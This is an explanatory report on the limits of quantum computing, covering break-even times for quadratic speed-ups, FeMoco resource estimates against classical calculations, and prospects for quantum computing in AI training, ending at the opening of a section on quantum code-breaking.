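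A generalization of the method gives quadratic speed-ups for optimization, for pricing financial products by random sampling and for parts of machine learning.

### Why quadratic speed-ups are fragile

A quantum computer with a quadratic speed-up takes fewer steps, but each step takes much longer. Suppose a quantum algorithm needs M steps where a classical one needs M^d, so that d is 2 for a quadratic speed-up and 4 for a quartic one. A quantum step takes t_q seconds. A classical step takes t_c seconds, and the classical user divides the work among P processors. The quantum computer finishes in M × t_q seconds and the classical processors in M^d × t_c / P. The two are equal at the break-even time:

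T = t_q × (t_q × P / t_c)^(1/(d − 1))

For a quadratic speed-up this becomes t_q² × P / t_c. If the quantum computer can solve a problem in less time than this, the classical processors solve it faster. The table assumes a quantum step of 0.01 seconds and a classical step of one microsecond on each of a million processors.

| Speed-up | Quantum steps at break-even | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
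| Quadratic (d = 2) | 10 billion | 10^8 seconds, or about three years |
| Cubic (d = 3) | 100,000 | About 17 minutes |
| Quartic (d = 4) | About 2,150 | About 22 seconds |

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, derived this formula and applied it using estimates for superconducting hardware. They calculated that one Toffoli gate would take about 170 microseconds, most of it spent making the gate's magic state. A classical processor can do the equivalent logic in less than a nanosecond. For a test that uses only 100 Toffoli gates, fewer than almost any useful test would need, a quadratic speed-up breaks even with a single processor core after 2.4 hours and with 3,000 processors after about a year. The comparison with 3,000 processors is fair because an error-corrected quantum computer might need thousands of them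 just for decoding.

They also examined simulated annealing, a common optimization method that makes random changes to a solution and gradually accepts fewer of the changes that make it worse. For a problem with 512 variables, the quantum version would have to run for 320 days to catch up with the classical version on one processor core. The classical version would have taken 4 × 10^15 steps by then, but it usually solves problems of that size in far fewer steps.

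Quantum computers with slower gates take much longer to break even, because the break-even time grows with the square of the quantum step time. If gates take 100 times as long, as Babbush and colleagues assume for trapped ions, the break-even time is 10,000 times as long, rising from 2.4 hours to almost three years.

Speeding up each step shortens the times in the table by the square of the gain. Babbush and colleagues think a large machine could make each step 10 to 100 times faster by producing magic states in parallel. A tenfold gain would reduce the three years in the table to 12 days. But this would take many more physical qubits, and the classical user could respond by renting more processors. Their conclusion is about early error-corrected machines, and a much faster design could overturn it. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), which applies a quadratic speed-up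 to a problem in finance, uses more efficient circuits and gives less pessimistic estimates, but still finds an advantage only for very large problems.

Hoefler and colleagues calculated how many elementary logic operations each step could contain if a quantum computer had to beat a classical one within about two weeks. With a quadratic speed-up, the limit is 68, too few for any realistic test. A cubic speed-up would raise it to 12.5 million and a quartic one to 712 million. They therefore list protein folding with Grover's algorithm, weather and climate simulation, and database search among the applications unlikely to benefit from current quantum algorithms.

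Quartic speed-ups would be much more useful, but they are harder to find. Hoefler and colleagues cite a proof that a quantum computer cannot gain more than a quartic speed-up on a problem without structure. For the broad range of practical problems, researchers have mostly proved quadratic speed-ups.

### FeMoco, the standard test problem

The speed of a chemical reaction falls exponentially with the height of the energy barrier that the molecules must cross. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 5, and an error of 5 kilocalories per mole changes it by a factor of more than 4,000. Chemists call accuracy to within 1 kilocalorie per mole "chemical accuracy".

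*Elucidating Reaction Mechanisms on Quantum Computers* (Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues, 2016) proposed FeMoco as a concrete target. This cluster of seven iron atoms, nine sulfur atoms, one molybdenum and one carbon is the working part of nitrogenase, an enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Nobody knows exactly how the enzyme does this at room temperature and normal pressure. Fertilizer factories make ammonia by the Haber-Bosch process, which needs high temperatures and pressures and uses a lot of energy.

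FeMoco is hard to simulate because its electrons interact strongly. The usual model covers 113 electrons that share 76 orbitals, which are regions around the atoms that can each hold two electrons. The electrons can be arranged in more than 10^35 ways, and an exact classical calculation would have to assign an amplitude to each arrangement. A quantum computer needs only 152 qubits to hold the same state, one for each place an electron can occupy. It would find FeMoco's energy by quantum phase estimation.

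1. A classical computer works out an approximate ground state, and the quantum computer prepares it.
2. The quantum computer applies gates that imitate the behavior of the electrons. In a state with a definite energy, all the amplitudes rotate together as complex numbers, at a rate set by the energy.
3. Extra qubits measure the rate of rotation through interference. Halving the error in the energy doubles the length of the calculation.
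4. The measurement picks out one energy level. The chance that it is the lowest equals the squared overlap between the prepared state and the true ground state, a measure of how alike they are. If the chance is low, the machine has to repeat the calculation many times.

The approximate state used in the first step can greatly affect how many runs are needed. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, calculated an approximate ground state for FeMoco and measured how much of it came from a single arrangement of electrons. The share was 44.7% with one choice of orbitals and 4.7% with another. A quantum computer starting from that arrangement alone would need about two runs on average in the first case and about 21 in the second.

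### How the quantum estimates have fallen

Reiher and colleagues used a smaller model of FeMoco with 54 orbitals. For an error of about 0.6 kilocalories per mole, they estimated 111 logical qubits and 10^14 T gates, which would take 12 days if each gate took 10 nanoseconds. Gates that fast would be thousands of times faster than current designs for error-corrected gates. The smaller model was also too easy. According to *Even more efficient quantum computations of chemistry through tensor hypercontraction* (2020), it missed most of the strong interaction between electrons, and a standard classical method came within about 3 kilocalories per mole of the nearly exact energy. Researchers then added the 76-orbital model, but many still report results for both.

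Most of the improvement since 2016 has come from mathematics. Better mathematical descriptions of the forces between electrons have reduced the number of resource-intensive gates for the smaller model to 3.4 × 10^8, according to *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025). These descriptions also increased the number of logical qubits needed tenfold, to 1,137.

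The estimated size of the physical machine has fallen more recently. In May 2026, Low, Huggins and colleagues, in *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, described a way to pack stored logical qubits up to 4.5 times as densely as in the ordinary surface code. The densest storage is slow to access, so they rearranged the calculation to use it rarely. The calculation for the smaller model would take just under a month with 89,000 physical qubits, or 1.1 hours with 1.1 million.

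Alice & Bob, a French company, builds cat qubits, which are superconducting qubits designed so that flips between 0 and 1 almost never happen, leaving mainly phase flips to correct. The company estimates in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026) that 6,808 cat qubits could handle the smaller model in 23.6 hours.

| Estimate | Orbitals | Physical qubits | Time for one energy |
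|---|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier best, 2025 | 54 | 3.2 million | 3 hours |
| Low and colleagues, smallest machine | 54 | 89,000 | Under a month |
| Low and colleagues, most efficient machine | 54 | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 54 | 6,808 cat qubits | 23.6 hours |
| Tensor hypercontraction, 2020 | 76 | 4 million | 4 days |
| Google's 2025 algorithm, standard surface code | 76 | 4.37 million | 8.7 hours |
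| Koh and colleagues, trapped ions | 76 | 15.7 million | 33 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 76 | 7,462 cat qubits | 3.3 days |

The 2020 figures for the larger model come from *How to Build a Quantum Supercomputer* (2024), which got 97 to 122 days with a different algorithm and its own hardware assumptions. The 8.7-hour figure is from *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026).

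All of these estimates are for machines that do not exist, and the smallest rely on the most optimistic assumptions. The estimate of 6,808 cat qubits requires a bit-flip rate of about one in 10^16, and it rises to about 12,000 at a rate of one in 10^11. Low and colleagues assume a physical error rate of 0.001 with independent errors, and did not fully simulate the densest layer of their code.

### The classical reply

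As late as January 2025, *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* described conventional methods as inadequate for FeMoco. A year later, a group led by Garnet Chan at Caltech calculated the ground-state energy of the 76-orbital model on classical computers. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error at about 1 kilocalorie per mole.

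Zhai and colleagues succeeded because they found a simpler way to describe the problem. Each iron atom in FeMoco has several unpaired electrons and behaves like a small magnet that points up or down. There are 35 possible patterns of these magnets. Some of the iron atoms also carry an extra electron, which can occupy different atoms and orbitals, and this brings the total to 78,750 starting configurations. Zhai and colleagues argue that each low-energy state is close to a single configuration, and that the difficulty is finding the right one among thousands. Earlier work had often treated the ground state as a complicated mixture of many configurations.

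The group used a method that takes little computation to select 840 of the 78,750 configurations. They then ranked these with more accurate methods that take more computation, until two or three remained. They calculated the final energies with two methods that have different weaknesses. Coupled-cluster theory starts from one configuration and adds corrections in which one, two, three or more electrons move at once. The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) represents the state as a chain of linked tables, and larger tables can capture more entanglement. Neither calculation was large enough to reach the answer directly, so the group extrapolated each to its exact limit. The two results differed by about 0.6 kilocalories per mole.

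The weak point of the final estimate is its reliance on extrapolation, because no theory guarantees that the trend continues. The largest density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) calculation gives a strict upper limit on the energy, but it is 8.76 kilocalories per mole above the final estimate. Quantum phase estimation would have a controllable error, provided the quantum computer started from a good approximate state.

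The extrapolation saves a large amount of computation. The main calculations took about 2.8 million processor-core hours, which would cost around $116,000 at the cloud price that Koh and colleagues use. Zhai and colleagues estimate that a DMRG calculation large enough to avoid extrapolation would take 4.08 billion core hours, or $168 million at the same price. The Frontier supercomputer would need 22.9 hours at its full theoretical speed, compared with the 8.6 hours they quote for a quantum computer.

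Koh and colleagues cite a second classical FeMoco calculation, presented at a supercomputing conference in 2026, that ran for 1.75 hours on 1,280 nodes. In November 2026, *exa-dmrg* reported a DMRG program that ran the 76-orbital model on 256 GPUs, 5.3 times as fast as on 32. The program's tables were larger than those in the Caltech calculation, but the two programs describe the electrons differently, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

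Quantum computing researchers have accepted the point. Kroell and colleagues now treat FeMoco as a benchmark for comparing quantum designs, not a demonstration of quantum advantage.

Quantum computers might still improve on the classical result, because the 76-orbital model leaves out many orbitals and the movement of the surrounding protein. Zhai and colleagues also studied a 404-orbital model, but with a less accurate method that could rank its low-energy states only to within about 5 kilocalories per mole. A quantum computer might tell these states apart. It would need at least 808 logical qubits to hold the state in the usual way, and more to do the calculation.

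### What a quantum answer would be worth

Koh and colleagues calculated the break-even price of quantum computing for seven molecular models, meaning the hourly charge at which a quantum calculation would cost as much as a classical one. They compared this with $7,000 an hour, the price of renting IonQ's 36-qubit Forte machine. That price is very optimistic for these calculations, which would need millions of physical qubits.

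| Model | Orbitals | Quantum running time | Break-even price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron-sulfur cluster (Fe4S4) | 36 | 1.04 days | About $170 |
| Ruthenium catalyst, medium model | 100 | 4.8 days | About $0.11 |
| Ruthenium catalyst, large model | 150 | 8.7 days | Up to $1,388 |
| FeMoco | 76 | 1.38 days | $721 to $12,114 |

Classical computers were cheaper for all seven models except FeMoco. Size was a poor guide to difficulty, since the 100-orbital ruthenium model was much easier for classical methods than the 36-orbital iron-sulfur cluster. Forecasts that assume quantum computers will take over above a certain number of orbitals are therefore unreliable.

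For FeMoco, the result depends on how one extrapolates the classical cost. With the Caltech group's estimate of 2.8 million core hours instead, the break-even price would be about $3,500 an hour on the trapped-ion machine that Koh and colleagues assume, and about $13,300 an hour on a superconducting machine that finished in 8.7 hours. For comparison, a billion-dollar quantum computer that ran continuously for five years would cost about $23,000 an hour, excluding power and staff.

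Classical computers can also handle some commercially important molecules. *Towards Quantum Advantage in Chemistry* (2025) describes running an algorithm meant for quantum computers on ordinary processors to study the iridium and platinum compounds used to emit light in displays. The researchers found that classical computers could handle calculations on these compounds that would require up to about 200 logical qubits on a quantum computer.

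However, classical methods can fail without warning. Koh and colleagues found that one of the published DMRG energies for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, was about 20 kilocalories per mole too high. The calculation had settled on the wrong state even though it met the usual tests for convergence. A quantum computer could provide an independent check in such cases.

*Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study with funding from the consulting firm Accenture, makes a broader economic comparison. It estimates when a quantum computer would first beat each common classical method on hardware of the same price. It gives two dates for each method, one assuming that the quantum running time grows with the square of the number of basis functions (the building blocks used to describe the electrons) and the other assuming that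 it grows with the cube.

| Classical method | Estimated first year if quantum time grows with the square | If it grows with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Full configuration interaction (exact) | 2031 | 2032 |
| Coupled cluster, with approximate triple excitations | 2034 | 2036 |
| Coupled cluster, single and double excitations | 2036 | 2044 |
| Second-order Møller-Plesset (moderate accuracy) | 2038 | After 2050 |
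| Hartree-Fock (low accuracy) | 2044 | After 2050 |
| Density functional theory (most widely used) | After 2050 | Never |

The spread arises because a quantum computer starts out about 10^13 times slower than a classical computer that costs the same. A quantum computer whose running time grows as N^3, where N is the number of basis functions, would make up that difference at about 29 basis functions against the exact classical method, whose time grows as 4^N. It would need more than 21,000 against a coupled-cluster method whose time grows as N^6. These figures leave out the extra time that high precision requires.

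The early dates are less impressive than they look, because few chemists use the exact method on large molecules. Approximations such as DMRG need far less computation, and the study did not model DMRG or machine-learned methods. A quantum computer that beat the exact method in 2031 might therefore still not beat the best classical method. The dates also depend on hardware improving as expected and on a good initial state being easy to prepare.

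### From faster calculations to faster technology

The original argument for simulating FeMoco was that understanding the enzyme could lead to better ways of making fertilizer. That understanding would require calculating far more than one energy. A full account of a reaction can involve thousands of steps, according to Reiher and colleagues, and each step needs energies for the molecules before, during and after it. Calculating 1,000 energies would take about a year on a machine with more than four million qubits, at 8.7 hours each, and about nine years on the much smaller cat-qubit machine, at 3.3 days each.

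Markus Reiher, who led the 2016 proposal, now argues for a different goal in *Utility-scale quantum computational chemistry* (Castaldo and Reiher, 2026). To be of general value, quantum computers would have to run routine calculations on arbitrary molecules, many at a time. Castaldo and Reiher write that hardly any chemical problems depend mainly on one highly accurate calculation. Chemists usually combine many calculations and experiments, and classical methods already handle most of the molecules involved well.

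Even then, calculation is only one part of developing a product. If simulation takes up a fraction f of the development time and becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If simulation takes 10% of development time, making it ten times faster speeds up development by about 10%, and making it instantaneous speeds it up by about 11%. The other 90% of the time is spent making samples, testing them, getting approval and building factories. The 10% figure is only an illustration, and the true share varies by industry, but eliminating simulation time would double the pace of development only if simulation took half the total time.

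This calculation assumes that developers keep testing the same designs in the same order, but more accurate simulation could change which designs they try. A project with ten rounds of development, each with one month of simulation and nine months of laboratory work, would take 100 months. Instant simulation would save ten of them. If better predictions instead ruled out half of the failed designs before anyone made them, the project might need only five rounds and take 50 months, even if simulation were no faster. Accurate simulation could also point to a material that nobody would have thought worth making, a gain the formula cannot represent.

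A few computationally demanding calculations might also improve many less demanding ones. Reiher and colleagues suggested using quantum results to check and adjust density functional theory, which chemists could then use to screen large numbers of molecules. Zhai and colleagues propose something similar using machine learning and accurate data from classical computers, so this benefit does not require a quantum computer.

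How much a project gains depends on why its designs fail. If they fail because the predicted energies are wrong, and classical methods cannot correct those errors, a quantum computer could save years of laboratory work. Castaldo and Reiher note that density functional theory often gives useful answers despite its errors, which suggests that only some projects would benefit in this way. Urgent or very valuable problems could justify the expense even if they are rare. The price comparison by Koh and colleagues and the dates from Gundlach and colleagues are based on the cost of a calculation, not the value of what someone might invent with it.

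When Reiher and colleagues proposed using a quantum computer to study nitrogen fixation, chemists had made only three dissolved catalysts that could do the natural enzyme's job under mild conditions. All three broke down after fewer than a dozen reactions. Accurate energies from a quantum computer could help explain why, and perhaps suggest a more durable molecule. Chemists would still have to make that molecule, show that it lasts, and compete on cost with existing ammonia plants.

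## Could quantum computers supply computing power for AI?

Forecasts of the computing power available for AI can leave out quantum hardware for now. Training a large AI model takes huge amounts of simple arithmetic and data, and quantum computers are slow at arithmetic and at loading data. Researchers have proved that quantum computers can learn some things far more efficiently than classical ones. However, the clearest cases either involve data from quantum experiments or save memory instead of time, and experiments have so far shown an advantage only on artificial tasks.

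### A training run on a quantum computer

Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The largest may have taken more, so 10^26 is a reasonable round figure for a large training run.

A quantum computer that performs one Toffoli gate every 10 microseconds, in line with the speed Hoefler and colleagues assumed, would perform about 3 × 10^12 in a year. The table applies this speed to a training run on 10^13 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model learns from.

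| Task | Steps | Time at 10 microseconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run, with no speed-up | 10^26 | About 32 trillion years |
| The whole run, with a full quadratic speed-up | 10^13 | About 3 years |
| Loading the data, one token per step | 10^13 | About 3 years |

For comparison, a data center with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 12 days at full speed.

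These figures are only illustrative, and in some ways they favor the quantum computer. They count a Toffoli gate as a full arithmetic operation, although multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes hundreds of them. They also assume a quadratic speed-up for the entire run, which nobody has found a way to achieve.

However, the table does not account for running machines in parallel. Several quantum computers could share the work, but a quadratic speed-up depends on one long, unbroken calculation. If 100 quantum computers divide up a Grover search, they finish only 10 times as fast as one, while 100 classical processors finish a classical search 100 times as fast as one. Cutting the time from three years to three months this way would take about 160 large error-corrected quantum computers.

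Using a trained model would also be slow. A typical language model performs about two operations per weight (an adjustable number in the model) for each token it produces. Without a speed-up, the same quantum computer would take 23 days to produce each token with a 100-billion-weight model.

Classical computing power is also growing quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You writes that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending on computing is growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, spending would grow 64-fold during the three years in the table.

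### The HHL algorithm

A quantum computer could still help if it had a much larger speed-up on some part of machine learning. Much of the hope for such a speed-up began in 2009, when Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for solving systems of linear equations, now called HHL. It inspired hundreds of other algorithms for machine learning, optimization and related mathematics, according to *The vast world of quantum advantage*.

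A system of linear equations can be written as Ax = b, where the table A and the list b contain known numbers and x is the list of unknowns. Fitting a straight line to data requires solving such a system. A classical computer needs at least one step per unknown just to write down the answer. The quantum algorithm HHL stores the unknowns as amplitudes, so 30 qubits can hold a billion of them, and under the right conditions the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns.

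The algorithm uses the fact that any b can be split into parts that A only stretches or shrinks, each by a fixed factor called its eigenvalue. Solving the equations means dividing each part by its eigenvalue. Suppose A has eigenvalues 1 and 1/2, and the matching parts of b have amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8.

1. The machine prepares qubits whose amplitudes represent b.
2. It uses quantum phase estimation, the method that would find FeMoco's energy, to record each part's eigenvalue in extra qubits.
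3. It rotates one more qubit by an amount that depends on the eigenvalue. For the outcome 0, this multiplies the first part by 1/2 and the second by 1, leaving amplitudes of 0.3 and 0.8.
4. It reverses the phase estimation, which clears the record of the eigenvalues.
5. It measures the rotated qubit. The outcome is 0 with a probability of 0.3² + 0.8², or 73%, and the remaining qubits then hold the solution in the correct ratio of 0.6 to 1.6. Otherwise the machine starts again.

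*Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (Perlin, He and colleagues, 2026) lists several conditions for an exponential speed-up, including that the machine must have efficient access to the numbers in A and b. A short formula can provide this access, but loading a billion separate measurements takes about a billion steps, which cancels the speed-up.

The matrix A must also be well-conditioned, meaning that the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, called the condition number, is not too large. The condition number is 2 in the example. If it were 1,000, the last step could succeed as rarely as once in a million attempts. Newer algorithms avoid most of these repeated attempts, but their running time still grows in proportion to the condition number.

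Reading out the answer is also a problem. Measuring the final qubits gives one random position in the list, and recovering all billion unknowns would take at least a billion runs, so the user can only ask for a summary, such as an average or a measure of how similar two solutions are. Perlin and colleagues therefore describe these algorithms as ways to prepare a quantum state for further use, rather than as direct solvers of ordinary equations.

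### Running HHL on logical qubits

Perlin and colleagues at JPMorganChase and Quantinuum have run a very small version of HHL on error-corrected qubits. According to Quantum.world, their paper appeared in Physical Review X on November 19, 2026. The paper also includes the optimization run on 12 logical qubits, which was larger than the HHL run.

The team used Helios to solve the Poisson equation, which relates electric charge to voltage, at four points arranged in a ring. The calculation used five logical qubits, each made of seven physical qubits. Extra qubits for gates and checks brought the total to 48 physical qubits. The calculation took between 677 and 821 physical two-qubit gates, depending on the number of rounds of error correction.

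Among runs that passed the team's checks, the best result had a fidelity of 0.97 ± 0.02. In more than 30% of runs, qubits that should have ended at 0 did not, indicating an error. Adding two rounds of error correction improved the result, but four rounds could make it worse. Perlin and colleagues conclude that their code is close to but has not reached break-even, the point at which encoded programs outperform unencoded ones.

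The individual gates were better than these results suggest. The circuit used 14 magic states and 28 two-qubit logical gates, each with an error rate of about 0.1%, so together they should have spoiled only about 4% of runs. The researchers suspect that the extra failures came from errors in waiting ions and errors that spread from one logical qubit to another, which tests of single gates can miss.

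A person could solve this four-point problem by hand, and the run avoided the main obstacles to a speed-up. The list b followed a simple pattern, so there was no large dataset to load. The condition number was only 2, but for a ring it grows with the square of the number of points, reaching about 100,000 at 1,000 points. A larger version of the problem would not have an exponential speed-up without an additional technique to reduce the condition number.

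### Ewin Tang's classical algorithms

Classical algorithms have also removed some of the claimed speed-ups. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash proposed a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers, which seemed exponentially faster than any classical method. Two years later Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match it, but found one that nearly did.

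Tang noticed that the quantum algorithm relied on a special data structure to load customers' ratings into qubits. A classical computer with the same structure can quickly pick ratings at random, each with a probability proportional to its square. If a customer's ratings are 3 and 4, it picks the first with probability 9/25 and the second with 16/25. Measuring a quantum state with amplitudes 3/5 and 4/5 gives the same probabilities.

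Such samples can help a program compare lists of ratings. To compare (3, 4) with (1, 2), the program could multiply matching entries and add the results, which gives 3 + 8 = 11. It could instead sample an entry from the first list, divide the matching entry in the second list by it, and multiply by 25, the sum of the squares of 3 and 4. This gives about 8.33 with probability 9/25 and 12.5 with probability 16/25, so the average is also 11. For lists with a billion entries, the program can get a good estimate by averaging the results from a modest number of samples, without reading the other entries.

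Tang and others also used the approach to find the main patterns in a dataset, group similar items and solve some linear systems. It works when a few patterns explain most of the data, as with customers who share a handful of tastes. It leaves HHL's speed-up intact for some kinds of matrix. Its running time also grows steeply with the number of patterns and the accuracy required, so it can be slow in practice. A smaller quantum speed-up may remain on some of these problems, but after Tang's work researchers could no longer claim an exponential one just by assuming that the data was already loaded.

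### Barren plateaus

Other researchers have tried to build quantum versions of neural networks. Their adjustable numbers are angles that control the gates in a circuit. Training the network involves estimating how a small change in each angle would affect the error, then adjusting the angles to reduce it.

In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that this signal almost vanishes in large random circuits. They called the effect a barren plateau because the error is nearly the same in every direction, so it is hard to tell which way to adjust the circuit. In a simple model with n qubits, the typical slope is about 2^(−n/2), and detecting it above the randomness of measurement takes about 2^n runs. With 50 qubits, adjusting one angle once would take about 10^15 runs, or 36 years at a million runs per second.

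Even without a barren plateau, quantum training lacks an important shortcut that classical training has. A classical computer can calculate how each weight in a neural network affects the output, all at once, with only a few times the work of running the network. The standard quantum method runs two altered versions of the circuit for each angle. With a million angles and 1,000 measurements per circuit, one training step would take two billion runs.

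Training can also get stuck at poor solutions that no small adjustment improves. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025) proved in *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* that the number of such solutions can grow exponentially even in a simple task that only swaps qubits. They address this by training small overlapping pieces of the circuit separately and then joining them. The number of poor solutions for each piece then stays constant as the whole circuit grows. This works for shallow circuits, which have only a few layers of gates.

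Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that the structure that lets many quantum models avoid barren plateaus and remain trainable also makes them easy to simulate on a classical computer, sometimes after first collecting data from a quantum computer. There are exceptions, and a useful quantum model would have to be one of them, since it must be both easy to train and hard to simulate.

### How quantum models compare with classical ones

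In 2024, Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld compared 12 popular quantum learning models with standard classical ones. The models sorted items from each of 160 small datasets into two groups, with the quantum models running on simulated quantum computers. The classical models did better overall without special tuning. Removing entanglement from a quantum model often left it performing as well as before, or better, so its quantum features contributed little. The tasks were small, and the results might not apply to much larger quantum computers.

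Huang and colleagues got a better result for quantum models by choosing a task that suits them. The models had to learn to produce random bit strings with the right probabilities for a given input. The researchers trained a quantum model on a classical computer and sampled from it on a superconducting chip with up to 68 qubits. They gave the same data to transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, and to XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The classical models could learn small versions of the task but fell well behind as it grew.

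The data came from the same family of quantum circuits as the quantum model, so the model had the right structure built in, while the transformer had to learn it from examples. Ordinary text and images do not come from such circuits, so the result gives little reason to expect a quantum advantage on them.

The 68-qubit experiment was also within reach of classical simulation. To estimate performance on a larger model that is harder to simulate, Huang and colleagues reused results from an earlier 67-qubit random circuit sampling experiment. They calculated that a quantum computer could learn and sample from this model in seconds, while the Frontier supercomputer would still do worse after about 18,000 years. This supports their claim that a model can be easy to train and hard to simulate. They say the remaining steps to a useful advantage are an open question.

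Spiropulu and Neven (2026) make a much more optimistic case for the technology in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*. Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory. Both expect AI to rely on quantum computers eventually, but on whether the theoretical advantages of quantum learning models matter in practice, they write, "We don't know yet." Researchers found by trial and error that classical neural networks work well, and Spiropulu and Neven think quantum models will need similar tests on machines that can handle realistic datasets.

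### Large datasets and quantum memory

Spiropulu and Neven's most direct argument about computing power is that a quantum computer could train certain neural networks in far fewer steps. Training a network with n weights on n examples takes a classical computer about t × n² steps for t passes through the data. They cite a proposed quantum algorithm that would take about n + t × log(n) steps for certain networks. With a trillion examples and ten passes, the classical method needs about 10^25 steps and the quantum one about 10^12. At 10 microseconds per step, the quantum computer would take about four months, nearly all of it spent loading the data, which it could then reuse to train other models.

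This saving depends on quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many stored items in superposition. Nobody has built one at a useful scale, and Spiropulu and Neven call an affordable, fault-tolerant version an open research question. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) note in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that the classical processors needed to operate a QRAM could often solve the original problem themselves.

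Zhao and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, propose a method called quantum oracle sketching that doesn't need QRAM. Suppose a dataset gives a yes-or-no answer for each of N items. Whenever a random example arrives, the machine slightly rotates that item's amplitude if the answer is yes, then discards the example, so it never has to store the dataset. After enough examples, the amplitude of each "yes" item has turned halfway around, which flips its sign. The test in Grover's algorithm performs the same operation.

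The method needs many examples. For a dataset of N items, using M examples gives an error of roughly N/M. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) explains that each time an algorithm consults the data, it uses up a separate batch of examples. The errors also add up, so an algorithm that consults the data Q times with a total error of ε needs about N × Q²/ε examples. For a million items, 100 consultations and an error of 10%, that is 10^11 examples. At 10 microseconds each, they would take about 12 days, and longer in practice because each example takes several gates.

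In return, the machine needs very little memory. Zhao and colleagues proved that for some forms of classification, pattern finding and solving linear equations, the number of qubits needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem size. A classical computer given the same number of examples needs memory that grows almost in proportion to the problem size, however long it runs. If the data also changes over time, a classical computer with too little memory needs vastly more examples. The proof does not depend on an unproven assumption about what classical computers can do, as the case for Shor's algorithm does.

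The researchers estimated the savings on real data using movie reviews and measurements of gene activity in blood cells. They calculated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could match classical methods that stored 10,000 to a million times as many numbers. But a million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes, far less than a phone can store. Sixty logical qubits might require 60,000 physical ones at the ratio Eisert and Preskill use. The savings would matter for data streams too large to store in full, such as those from particle colliders.

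A classical computer with enough memory for the whole dataset would take a similar number of steps, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may finish sooner because its gates are faster. Quantum oracle sketching could therefore reduce the memory some tasks need, but it does not replace the arithmetic in a training run.

An independent study, *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026), also found practical obstacles. The quantum state must survive while all the examples arrive, and the machine must accept new data in the middle of a calculation, whereas current quantum computing services usually run circuits prepared in advance. Markidis adapted the method to use such circuits and tested it on matching DNA sequences. It needed relatively few examples, but the circuits were still too long for current machines, and preparing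 them in advance gives up the guaranteed memory saving.

### Learning from quantum data

The advantage is clearest when the data is quantum, because there is no classical dataset to load. Suppose an experiment produces many copies of an unknown quantum state. The conventional approach is to measure each copy separately and analyze the results on a classical computer. A quantum computer can store two copies and measure them jointly, which reveals relationships that separate measurements mostly destroy. For some properties of an n-qubit state, the number of copies needed grows exponentially with n when they are measured separately, but roughly in proportion to n when they are measured jointly.

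Researchers from Google, Caltech, Harvard and elsewhere proved that such a gap exists and demonstrated it in 2022 with up to 40 superconducting qubits. A better classical algorithm can't close the gap, because the separate measurements don't contain enough information. Spiropulu and Neven suggest using the method in searches for dark matter and in particle physics.

Quantum computers could also produce data to train ordinary AI models. Spiropulu and Neven give the example of the hot, dense plasma inside a fusion experiment, which lasts for billionths of a second or less. They estimate that collecting one second of such data in the laboratory would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars, while a large quantum computer could simulate the same conditions. As with chemistry, the value of this data would depend on how well classical computers could simulate those conditions. Forecasters of AI progress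 could count it as a new source of training data, but not as additional computing power for training.

To learn directly from nature, a quantum computer would also need sensors that pass on quantum states without measuring them first. The 2022 experiment didn't need such sensors because it prepared its states on the same chip that analyzed them. Spiropulu and Neven say practical use still requires sensors with entangled probes and a reliable way to transfer their states to a quantum processor.

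## How large a quantum computer would break today's encryption?

By the leading estimates, a superconducting quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin in about 20 minutes. One with just under a million could break a standard RSA key in about five days. Both estimates assume scaled-up versions of today's chips, which have about 100 qubits. Designs that rely on less proven hardware would need roughly 10,000 to 100,000 qubits. In 2019 the best estimate for RSA was 20 million qubits, and most of the reduction since has come from better mathematics and error-correcting codes.

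### The two problems behind public-key encryption

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met exchange secrets. Each user publishes one key and keeps another private, and the system is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Public-key encryption protects web traffic, encrypted messages, software updates, electronic passports and cryptocurrencies.

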